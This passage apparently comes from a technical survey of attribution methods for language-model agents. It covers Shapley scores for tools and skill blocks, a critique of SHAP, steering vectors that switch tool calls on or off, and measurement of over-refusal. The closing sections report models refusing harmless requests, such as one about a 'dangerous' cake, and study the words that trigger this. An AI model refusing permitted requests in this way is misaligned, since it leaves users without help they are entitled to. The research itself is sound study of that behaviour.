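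To explain why an agent called a calculator, an auditor has to keep the calculator available throughout and divide the credit among other inputs, such as the user's messages, the earlier results and the sentences in the tool descriptions. Dividing the credit for the call among the tools themselves doesn't explain the choice, because an agent can't call a tool that isn't there. If the agent calls the calculator whenever it is available, the calculator gets a score of 1 and every other tool gets 0, so the auditor learns nothing new.

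The number of runs also still grows exponentially, because sampling a fixed proportion of all subsets takes roughly twice as many runs with each added tool. With 20 tools, sampling half of the subsets takes over 500,000 runs for a single prompt. Sampling a fixed number of random orders would avoid this growth.

When tools overlap, a Shapley method has a clear advantage over leave-one-out. It would give two interchangeable search tools equal, positive scores, while leave-one-out would give each of them zero. Horovicz acknowledges that the scores don't show such interactions directly, and that the method ignores the order of the calls and covers only single exchanges.

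### Spending runs where outcomes vary

Long written instructions raise the same computational problem. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are step-by-step procedures that an agent reads before a task. It divides a skill into blocks, treats each block as a player, and keeps the remaining blocks in their original order when some are missing. The value of a set of blocks is the agent's success rate on three fixed test cases, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

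For three skills with 9 to 11 blocks, the researchers computed exact Shapley values by testing every combination of blocks, between 512 and 2,048 per skill. Many blocks had identical leave-one-out scores but different Shapley values. The researchers then calculated the average success rate of all combinations that excluded each method's top-ranked blocks. This rate fell fastest for the Shapley ranking. But the Shapley values came from the same measurements, so this test, like the removal test for AgentSHAP, isn't independent.

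To reduce the number of combinations tested, their sampling algorithm starts with the empty skill, the full skill, each block alone and the skill without each block. Any two tested combinations that differ by a single block give one measurement of that block's effect. The algorithm groups these measurements by block and by how many other blocks were present. It then repeatedly picks a new combination that differs by one block from each of several combinations already tested. It prioritises groups with few or widely varying measurements. It also favours new combinations whose tested neighbours did badly, and a neighbour that failed all three test cases counts four times as much as one that passed them all.

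Success often changes abruptly. If the agent fails with one combination of blocks and succeeds when it gets one more, the added block has a large effect there. Where almost every combination succeeds, another run usually measures an effect of zero. The locations of the abrupt changes aren't known in advance, so the algorithm uses the variation in past measurements to search for them.

The budget for a skill with $n$ blocks was $3n^2$ combinations, or 243, 300 and 363 for the three skills. In a pilot with ten blocks, the first 99 combinations gave 206 measurements of single blocks, compared with 130 from random orders. At small budgets, the algorithm also came closer to the exact values than the other estimators Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried. For a skill with 20 blocks, the same rule would allow 1,200 combinations, a small fraction of the number needed to test half of all subsets. Because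 the algorithm is designed to choose unusual combinations, its averages are biased, and they recommend it for ranking blocks rather than for estimating exact values.

The content of the blocks partly supports the rankings. In a skill for repairing factory schedules, a piece of code that showed when to consider a different machine scored 0.1155. In a skill for writing offer letters, a sentence explaining what causes a quirk in Word documents scored −0.0194. The researchers describe the valuable blocks as those that connect a condition to an action the agent can take. With three test cases per combination, though, a score as small as −0.0194 may be noise. The scores also measure success across tasks, so a block could determine which tool an agent calls and still score zero if both tools lead to the right result.

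*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* assigns credit without further runs. Its method turns the record of one run by a team of agents into a graph of which statements supported later ones, as judged by a language model, and derives the value function from that graph. This takes much less computation than rerunning the team without each agent, but the scores depend on the language model's judgments.

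### An irrelevant input with the highest score

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) raises a more fundamental objection: SHAP's value function can give an irrelevant feature a larger score than every relevant one. The paper defines relevance by logic. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped. An irrelevant feature belongs to no such set, and to no minimal set of changes that would alter the output.

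Their example is an abstract function of four yes-or-no features, which an invented story makes easier to follow. Suppose an agent escalates a case when test mode is off and exactly one of three checks fails. In the actual case, test mode is off, no check fails, and the agent doesn't escalate. Holding the three checks at "passed" guarantees this result, so they form a sufficient set, and it is the only minimal one. Test mode is irrelevant, since turning it on would change nothing. If any single check failed, the agent would escalate.

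SHAP's value function uses the average output over all possible values of the features not yet fixed. In this example, every combination of values is equally likely, and an escalation counts as 1. The table shows how the average changes once test mode is fixed as off.

| Checks already fixed at "passed" | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
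| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test mode is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the four changes, 0.172. The same calculation gives each check −0.120. The four scores add up to −3/16, which is the actual output of 0 minus the overall average of 3/16, as the efficiency property requires. Test mode has the largest score in absolute terms, even though it is the irrelevant feature.

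Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one, and this is not rare among small functions. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features and found that it happened for at least one input in 61.7% of them. Across all individual inputs, the rate was about 10%. In only 1.9% of the functions did an irrelevant feature have the highest score of all for at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features from four up.

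*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also examines decision trees that other people had published. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 19.7% of the possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for about 17% of those to another tree.

The problem also occurs with outputs that aren't yes-or-no, as a smaller example shows. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe a model with two features. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. In the case being explained, both features are 1. The first feature guarantees the output on its own, but its SHAP score is zero. Fixing it first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it second lowers the average from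 5/4 to 1, so the two changes cancel. The second feature scores 1/4. An auditor who used an agent's log-odds as the value could get the same kind of cancellation.

### Is the score wrong, or does it measure something else?

Huang and Marques-Silva report and reject the criticism of their work that relevance and average contribution are simply different quantities. They argue that when a feature that determines the output gets a score of zero, the scores will mislead people however they are interpreted. They also quote an earlier justification of the method, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

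The reply is right about the mathematics. The dummy axiom requires a zero score only for a feature that never changes the value of any combination, and test mode changes the value of most of them. Someone who knew nothing about the checks would have good reason to think an escalation more likely on learning that test mode was off, and the score of 0.172 correctly describes that change in expectation. But an auditor asking why the agent didn't escalate this case wants to know what the result depended on, and test mode is the wrong answer to that question. The objection therefore refutes the common reading of the scores as a list of what mattered in one decision, but not Shapley's theorem.

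The objectors' own position has moved in this direction. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead traces the fault to the value function and sets out properties that a better one should have. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a replacement modelled on Shapley and Shubik's work on voting. It depends only on whether a set of features is sufficient for the actual output. With values of 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others,

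$$f(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the escalation example, a set has the value 1 only if it contains all three checks, so each check gets 1/3 and test mode gets zero. Adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so the new scores measure how often each feature is pivotal. Every relevant feature gets a positive score and every irrelevant one gets zero.

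The toy refund agent already has this property, even though its value function uses deletion. Adding evidence can only turn the refund on, so a part that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is never pivotal, which is why the policy note scored zero at a threshold of 6.5. The objection applies when a part can push the outcome in different directions depending on what else is present, which happens easily with real prompts. For example, a note saying "follow the customer's instructions" might lead to a refund alongside one message and prevent it alongside another. Using a fixed baseline for missing features instead of an average is not a general fix either. Huang and Marques-Silva report that it produced even more of these problems in their first experiments.

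The new value function takes a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* reports that the alternatives it proposes are at least as hard to compute as the original. A program can check every possible value of the remaining features for a small decision tree, but for a language-model agent those features are other pieces of text, and nobody can try every message a customer might have written. Létoffé and colleagues also define explanations relative to a sample of a model's behaviour. An auditor could do the same by replacing the other parts of the context with a few hundred realistic alternatives, and could then report that the complaint and the memory were sufficient for the refund in every context tested.

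## Which internal state decides whether and which tool is called?

An auditor who has a model's weights can intervene on the model's internal states as well as on its context. In 2026, three groups did this to find the states that control whether a model calls a tool and which tool it calls.

### Patching and steering

A language model processes text in layers. Each token's position has a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. The list at the last position of the prompt matters most here, because after the final layer the model converts it into logits for the next token.

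Activation patching, the direct test that attribution patching approximates, copies a state from one run into another. Gong and colleagues used it on their pairs of coding requests, in which Qwen3-8B calls a tool for "write" but answers in prose for "discuss". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the state at every layer and position.
2. Run the "discuss" prompt again, but at one layer and one position replace the state with the one from the "write" run.
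3. Let the later layers recompute from the altered state, and check whether the first output token now opens a tool call.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If $x^c$ is the prompt that leads to a call, $x^*$ is the one that doesn't, and $h_j^{(l)}$ is the state at layer $l$ and position $j$, then patching position $q$ gives

$$\tilde h_j^{(l)}=\begin{cases}h_j^{(l)}(x^c) & j=q\\ h_j^{(l)}(x^*) & j\neq q\end{cases}$$

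A successful swap at the last position, late in the network, is not very informative on its own. The state after the final layer completely determines the next token's logits, so swapping it is bound to work. A successful swap is more informative if it is made in an earlier layer or copies only a small part of the state.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the state instead of copying a state from a matched run. Researchers average the states from runs that lead to a behaviour, subtract the average from runs that don't, and add the difference $v$ to a new run with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

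$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

A vector counts as sufficient if adding it produces the choice in runs that lacked it, and as necessary if subtracting it stops the choice in runs that had it. Gong and colleagues put both on a scale using the logit of the marker that opens a tool call:

$$\mathrm{Suff}=\frac{z^{*+v}-z^{*}}{z^{c}-z^{*}},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=\frac{z^{c}-z^{c-v}}{z^{c}-z^{*}}$$

Here $z^c$ and $z^*$ are the marker's average logits on the two kinds of prompt, and the other superscripts show where the vector was added or subtracted. A value of 1 means the vector moves the logit as far as changing the verb does. "Necessary" is a strong word for this test, because subtracting a vector pushes the model away from a call as well as removing support for one.

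### One verb and the decision to call

Gong and colleagues had 500 of these pairs, filtered to show the contrast. They used 300 to find the relevant state and 200 to test it. Each prompt offered a tool for writing files.

The swap worked at the verb's position in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, copying the last position's state restored the tool call in all 200 test pairs.

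The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two states at that point over the 300 other pairs. Adding it made the model call the tool on every test prompt with a verb such as "discuss", and subtracting it stopped every call on prompts with a verb such as "write". The sufficiency score was 1.03 and the necessity score 1.04. In a separate check with 300 test pairs, adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 still induced calls, but on only 18.7% of prompts.

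The model's states distinguish the two kinds of verb long before they determine the choice. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of request using the last position's state at layer 1. But the difference along the tool-call vector stayed near zero for the first fifteen layers and rose sharply only in layers 20 to 23. Finding the verb in an early state therefore shows that the information is available there, not that the model has already used it to make the choice.

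Sufficiency can also be too easy to show. Gong and colleagues searched for a small group of attention heads and other components that carried the choice, and found 18. Copying the outputs of these components from runs with tool calls into runs without calls recovered the entire difference in the score. Random groups of the same size recovered 98% of it, so many components evidently carry enough of the signal to pass a sufficiency test. In the reverse test, replacing the outputs of the 18 components in the runs with calls removed only 60% of the difference.

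### A readiness to call

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt's format, rather than the verb "write", makes the model ready to call a tool, and that verbs such as "discuss" suppress this readiness.

Besides the user's request, their prompts contained role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template for formatting a call. They removed these parts in various combinations on 200 tasks and measured the average probability that the first token would open a call. The neutral verbs included "handle" and "consider".

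| Parts included | Neutral verb | Analysis verb, such as "discuss" |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| All but the tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| All but the format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Only the format template | 1.000 | 0.995 |

With only the template, the model was almost certain to begin a call, even though the prompt described no tool. Adding the tool description made the choice depend much more on the verb. Filler of the same length also widened the gap between the two kinds of verb, but by less, so some of the effect came from the extra text alone. The prompt also had to contain a task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls.

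The effect of the verb "write" therefore depends on the alternative, as with the margin between two tools. On another set of 300 tasks, the model called the tool 100% of the time with verbs like "write", 86.7% of the time with neutral verbs, and never with verbs like "discuss". "Write" accounts for the whole difference from "discuss" but adds only 13.3 percentage points over a neutral verb, where a template that the user never sees explains most of the calls.

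To find where the suppression came from, Gong and colleagues used transcoders, separately trained models that approximate part of a layer's output as a sum of many simple features. Features more active for verbs like "discuss" contributed more to the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Switching off five of the 655,360 features in layers 20 to 23 raised the call rate on these prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. The five features accounted for only about 9% of the difference along the tool-call vector, so most of the suppression came from elsewhere.

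The same verb can also suppress calls to one tool and prompt calls to another. Requests beginning with "review" led to calls 4% of the time with the file-writing tool and 100% of the time with a tool for submitting reviews. For requests beginning with "write", the rate was 100% with the file-writing tool and 34% with the review tool.

### The same vector in longer runs

Because short coding prompts differ greatly from the work of a real agent, Gong and colleagues also applied the vectors to recorded customer-service runs from the τ²-Bench benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, these runs had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. The researchers kept the conversation the same and altered only the model's internal state at the next decision point. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the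 model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% and 0.0% of these choices, respectively.

The results for other models, each with its own vector, varied widely.

| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls suppressed by a random vector | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
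| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

Random vectors induced no calls in any model. The vectors for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral came from customer-service conversations rather than coding requests, so those two rows are a weaker test of transfer.

Qwen3-8B still made nearly two-thirds of the calls under a vector that had stopped every call in the coding pairs. The vector lowered the marker's logit by an average of 5.55, so the remaining calls probably had larger margins to begin with. Results on the filtered pairs overstated how well one vector could control the choice.

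Suppression also needs a control more than induction does, because a large enough disturbance can stop a call even if the disturbance is unrelated to tools. In another test, the requests implied a need for a tool without using an action verb. At 1.5 times the usual strength, the tool-call vector stopped all of Qwen3.5-9B's calls, but a random vector stopped 73.8% of them.

### Turning the call rate up and down

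In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a similar vector without matched pairs. They gave the model a few thousand questions along with a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, and ranked the questions by the probability that the first token would open a tool call. The vector is the average state for the top-ranked questions minus the average for the bottom-ranked ones. To steer the model, they added the vector at every position in one layer.

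At a strength of −2, all five tested models stopped calling tools. At +2, four called a tool on every question, and the fifth, Qwen3-4B, went from calling one on 7% of questions to 82%. Qwen3-4B still mostly chose tools that suited the task. All its calls on factual questions went to search, 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of those on text and date problems went to Python. Whether to call a tool and which tool to call therefore seem to be partly separate choices, which supports treating them as separate targets.

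The extra calls often helped. On questions about obscure people and places, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. Chen and colleagues took these questions from the least popular tenth of a dataset, where searching is most likely to help. Stronger steering damaged the output. Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls at a strength of +3, and Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b called tools with invalid or unrecognised names at high strengths.

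They also tested whether the state's position along this vector, a single number called the projection, determines the choice by itself. Adding the vector shifts each question's projection but preserves the differences between questions, so they instead set the projection to the same value for every question. The table gives the resulting call rates on 150 questions, with projections in standard deviations from the model's usual average.

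| Projection | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5% | 37% |
| 2 below average | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 61% |
| 2 above average | 11% | 100% |
| 3 above average | 16% | 100% |
| Set to zero | 11% | 90% |

Changing the projection alone could move Gemma's call rate across almost its whole range. In Qwen3-4B, it raised the rate to only 16%, while adding the vector raised it to 82%. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B's choice depends on the projection together with other features of the question. The two interventions may also differ in size, which could account for part of the gap.

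The last row shows that deleting a direction from a model's state can be misleading. Deleting the direction for calling tools increased the number of calls in both models. The projection onto this direction was usually negative, so setting it to zero raised it well above its average. Zero is not a neutral baseline here, and neither is an all-zero embedding for integrated gradients.

The methods in both studies work best when a model chooses at its first output token. Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without visible reasoning, and Chen and colleagues had to bypass reasoning in models that normally do it first. When a model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it acts, the state at the end of the prompt may not yet contain the choice.

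### Which tool the agent calls

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice between tools. Its main prompts list the tools, give the user's request and begin the tool call, stopping just before the tool's name. The prompt has therefore already settled whether to call a tool, and the model chooses only which one.

For each tool, they averaged the model's last-position states over two or three example requests, which gave one tool vector per tool. Subtracting tool $a$'s vector from tool $b$'s gives a steering vector from $a$ to $b$:

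$$d_{a\to b}=\bar h_b-\bar h_a$$

Wu and colleagues tested the vectors on requests not used to build them, with 15 tools and thus 210 ordered pairs. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding 0.7 times the vector at the last layer changed the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. In the three models they examined closely, random vectors switched the call in no more than three of the 210 pairs.

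They also increased the strength gradually for four pairs of tools in three models. The state's similarity to the two tool vectors changed smoothly, but the tool the model named changed all at once, at a point that varied with the pair and the model. This threshold effect makes gradients uninformative.

The models filled in arguments for whichever tool they had named, however poorly it fitted the request. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from the alarm tool to the stock-price tool on "Set alarm for 7am", it looked up the ticker ALRM. Supplying the new tool's name without steering had a similar effect on the arguments. Arguments that suit a tool are therefore poor evidence that the model had a reason for choosing it.

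### When names begin alike

Much of the failure to switch tools came from names that start with the same token. Four of the 15 tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. Steering at the last layer, just before the name begins, changes only the logits for the name's first token. When a weather request is steered towards the news tool, that token is "get" either way, and the model then completes the name as get_weather.

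This accounts for the 78%. None of the 12 pairs within the "get" group can switch. Each of the other 11 tools can switch to at most one of the four, which rules out another 33 pairs and leaves 165 of the 210. The three strongest models switched on 161 to 163 pairs. When the researchers wrote the shared part of the name into the prompt and steered at its last token, three smaller models switched tools in 31 to 36 of 36 trials within the "get" group. An auditor should therefore look for the choice between two such tools at the token where their names diverge.

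Steering was less successful with realistic tools. With tool lists from existing benchmarks and newly worded requests, the eight models switched to the exact target tool in 31% to 53% of trials. In tests on three models with randomly sampled tools, the success rate fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150. In at least 90% of the failures, the model began with the right word but completed a different name.

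### Is the vector more than a boost to a name?

A steering vector could switch the call just by raising the logit of the new tool's name, in which case the switch would not be evidence of how the model chooses. To test this, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vector that directly changes the logits of the tool names and rescaled the rest to the original length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs switched.

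| Model | Middle layer, whole vector | Middle layer, part removed | Last layer, whole vector | Last layer, part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

At the last layer, the vector's effect came almost entirely from raising the new name's score. Forcing the model to write the first token of the new name worked even better, switching 137, 165 and 159 pairs. In the middle layers, nearly all of the effect came from the rest of the vector. A vector of the same length that only raised the new name's score switched just 2, 45 and 6 pairs there.

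The middle-layer results are better evidence of a state the model uses to choose a tool. Wu and colleagues selected these layers because the two kinds of vector differed most there, but the advantage remained when they tested other requests at the same layers.

### Reading the choice before the call

One can also predict which tool a request needs by finding the tool vector most similar to the model's state at the end of the prompt. Accurate predictions don't show that the state contains a decision, because the request usually makes the right tool obvious. Wu and colleagues compared these predictions with those of a small text encoder that saw only the request. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls, the encoder identified the right tool 81% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for the states of three instruction-tuned models. On MetaTool, where the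 ten candidate tools are similar to one another, the encoder scored 75% and the models' states scored 43% to 77%.

A better test is whether the prediction still matches the model's choice when that choice changes for a reason unrelated to the request. Wu and colleagues shuffled MetaTool's lists of tools and examined the cases where the model's answer changed. Predictions from Gemma 3 4B's last-layer state matched the model's answer for the same list order 172 times and its answer for the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither of these results passed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. At this point in the prompt, only Gemma's state showed clear evidence of information specific to the model's own choice.

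Wu and colleagues also used the vectors to flag likely errors before the call. They reasoned that a call is more likely to be wrong if the state is almost equally similar to two tool vectors. On BFCL, the gap between the two similarities predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

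These figures rest on only 10 to 19 errors per model, and they mostly reflect how the researchers built the vectors. Some tools had no other example requests, so their vectors came from their descriptions. Nearly all the errors occurred on lists where at least two tools had example requests. Predicting errors from that property alone, without using any model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63.

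MetaTool provides a larger test, with 252 to 284 errors per model. The gap scored 0.75 for Gemma, 0.53 for Qwen and 0.80 for Llama. The margin between the first tokens of the two leading tool names scored 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80 in the same order, so looking inside the model offered little overall advantage. The vectors also did not correct calls reliably. Replacing the most suspicious tenth of Gemma 3 4B's BFCL calls with the tool whose vector was closest corrected one call and made 19 correct calls wrong.

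### Controlling a choice and explaining one

Suppose the toy refund agent has an internal dial, $D$, that normally stays at zero:

$$s=4C+3M+2P+10D$$

Setting the dial to 1 produces a refund whatever the agent has read, and setting it to −1 stops the refund even when all three parts of the context are present, so the dial passes the tests of sufficiency and necessity. But it was at zero in the run under audit, and would also have been at zero without the complaint or the memory, so it played no part in why the agent issued this refund.

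A steering vector might be a dial of this kind, so an auditor needs evidence that the state along the vector varied and that this variation affected the choice. Gong and colleagues provide such evidence for their verb pairs. In layers 20 to 23, they swapped the outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) between paired runs. On prompts with verbs like "discuss", this raised the call rate from 3% to 95%. When they then restored only the projection onto the tool-call vector to its original value, the call rate fell to zero. When they instead restored everything except the projection, the rate was 99.5%. In these pairs, then, the blocks affected the choice through the state along the vector.

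Wu and colleagues took the natural difference between the states for two requests and copied only the part along the steering vector. They examined 29 layers, across five models, where copying the whole difference substantially affected the margin between the two tools. Copying the part along the vector produced 30% to 84% of that effect, and copying only the remainder produced 17% to 49%. The vector therefore captured part of what distinguished the two runs, but recording only the model's position along it would have missed much of the rest.

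Both results concern contrasts the researchers chose between two verbs or two requests. If an agent issues a refund after reading ten pages of policies and messages, something else may have caused the choice. An auditor could test whether a memory acted through the tool-call state by running the model with and without the memory and comparing the projections. If they differ, the auditor could restore the memory, set only the projection to its value from the run without it, and measure the change in the margin. A large change would show that the memory acted at least partly through that state. If the projections are the same, the memory influenced the choice in some other way, even if the vector can start or stop every refund the agent makes.

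## What makes a model refuse a harmless request?

Qwen3-8B opens every tool call with the same special marker, so researchers can read its readiness to call a tool from one logit. A refusal usually has no such marker. A model can decline with "I can't", "I'm sorry", "It is not appropriate" or a polite change of subject. Refusing is still a discrete choice, but its probability is a sum over every answer $y$ that counts as a refusal of the request $x$:

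$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{refusals}}P(y\mid x)$$

The probability that a model refuses a request is the sum of the probabilities of every answer that would count as a refusal. Nobody can list all of these answers, so researchers measure something simpler instead. This substitution matters most for over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process. An explanation of an over-refusal is reliable only to the extent that the simpler measure tracks the model's actual probability of refusing.

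### Openings and lists of openings

The simplest stand-in for refusal is the first token of the answer. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares "I", as in "I am sorry", with "Here", as in "Here are the steps". The margin between the two tokens has a usable gradient. But "I" can also begin a helpful answer, and the same paper notes that attribution patching struggles with behaviour that spans several tokens. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a broader measure that adds up the first-position probabilities of several refusal openings, which someone has to list by hand. It also describes avoiding the problem by training the model to begin its refusals with a special token.

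A longer opening is less ambiguous. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal by the log-probability of "I can't". They collected Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's full answers to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled the answers using a language model and human review. About 88% of the refusals began with "I can't". But its log-probability separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.764, so in nearly a quarter of random pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, the answered prompt scored higher.

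These two figures are compatible because coverage describes only the wording of refusals after they occur, not the scores of prompts that the model answers. Habibi and colleagues also report very low log-probabilities, even for refused prompts. When they predicted the score from the model's internal features, the best cut-offs for refusal were between −25.7 and −28.2. A log-probability of −28 is less than one chance in a trillion, which is hard to reconcile with a model that opens most of its refusals with "I can't". The score may therefore not be the probability that a real answer starts with those words.

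The AUROC is also weak evidence about over-refusal, because nearly all the refusals in the data were of harmful requests. The model refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts, or about 66 of 5,500.

An attribution to one opening can confuse a change of wording with a change of decision. Suppose a model has these invented probabilities:

| Request | "I can't" | "I'm sorry" | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
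| Complete | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Without the greeting | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Without the word "kill" | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Removing the greeting halves the probability of "I can't", so the greeting gets a large score even though the chance of a refusal stays at 0.80. Removing "kill" lowers the chance of a refusal to 0.60, but the word gets a score of zero.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals. The sum can reveal a tendency to refuse before the model's answers change. While Qwen2.5-1.5B was being fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and refusals of toxic prompts, the sum rose to about 10% for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

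The list includes both "I'm not able" and a longer sentence that begins the same way, so the sum counts the longer sentence twice. It also includes "No,", even though many harmless answers correctly begin that way.

### Reading the whole answer

A person or another model can instead read the complete answer and label it. This measures the choice most directly, but the label has no gradient with respect to the request, so an auditor has to change the request and sample new answers.

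Searching answers for set phrases takes less compute but misses indirect refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked 200 answers from 32 models against human labels. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, while a model trained to recognise refusals agreed with the human labels 90% of the time. The errors can also differ between models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), phrase matching found fewer over-refusals in a base model's answers than a judge model did (0.4% against 3.2%), but it usually found more in the answers of fine-tuned versions.

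Judges use conflicting definitions of refusal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts an answer that offers only a safe alternative as a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count only an explicit statement that the assistant can't, won't or may not help, even if it then helps. An auditor could therefore find that a word caused a refusal under one definition and had no effect under the other.

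Two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, two judge models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The main judge's agreement with a native speaker was 0.85 to 0.91 in most of the Indian languages tested but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

A judge can also refuse to label items. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a task while another declined none, and warns that the missing labels aren't a random sample. Some refusals also contain no text to judge. In one set of tests in *RefusalBench* (2026), most refusals by Anthropic's models arrived as a content-filter label from the company's interface. If a separate filter produced that label, attribution to the model's tokens could not explain it.

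### Alarming words

Several studies have traced over-refusals to individual words. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to build 582 harmless requests. GPT-4o rewrote and combined requests, and the search favoured versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused confidently. The paper then used gradients to find the three tokens in each request that contributed most to the refusal. Words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" consistently scored highest.

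The model refused a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, and those two words had large gradients. When the researchers changed them to "bold" and "burst", the model answered, and the large gradients shifted to words such as "recipe" and "cake". Changing "bomb the test" to "fail the test" had the same effect on a question about school.

Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies on alarming words and neglects the harmless context. The gradients support the first claim better than the second. The search prompted GPT-4o to add violent, prejudiced and otherwise sensitive words, so the requests were full of them. The researchers also ran the attribution with a system prompt that encouraged refusals. And the size of a gradient doesn't show whether a word makes refusal more or less likely. The swaps are more direct evidence, but the researchers made them by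 hand for a few chosen examples.

Other models show some of the same sensitivities. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) found that tokens related to theft or insults ranked highly across model families. Other tokens, such as "sneak" and the word fragment "ians", were more model-specific and often ranked highly in Qwen and Gemma models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) looks for such words with SHAP, token removal and integrated gradients side by side, a useful precaution because the methods can disagree.

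### Replacing one word

A word-replacement test can show whether an alarming word changes the model's actual answers, and in which direction. The replacement is a change the user could have made, and the researcher can replace an unimportant word as a control.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, using harmless requests that each model tended to refuse. To choose a word to replace, they used leave-one-out, deleting each word in turn and measuring the change in an internal state linked to refusal. They replaced the chosen word with a synonym that had no harmful associations, sampled ten answers, and had a judge label them. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

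A synonym may also change the request. A separate model, GPT-6 Luna, judged that only 61% of the replacements left the request the same, compared with 81% to 86% in the control conditions. Among the replacements that passed this check, the fall was 2 to 16 points. So changes in meaning probably caused some, but not all, of the original effect.

Changing one word also left most refusals in place. In a second version of the test, which used a ranking of the whole vocabulary to choose the word to replace, refusals fell most in Qwen3.5-27B, from 90% to 61%. Some of the remaining refusals may be overdetermined, for instance if "dangerous" and "explode" are each enough to cause a refusal.

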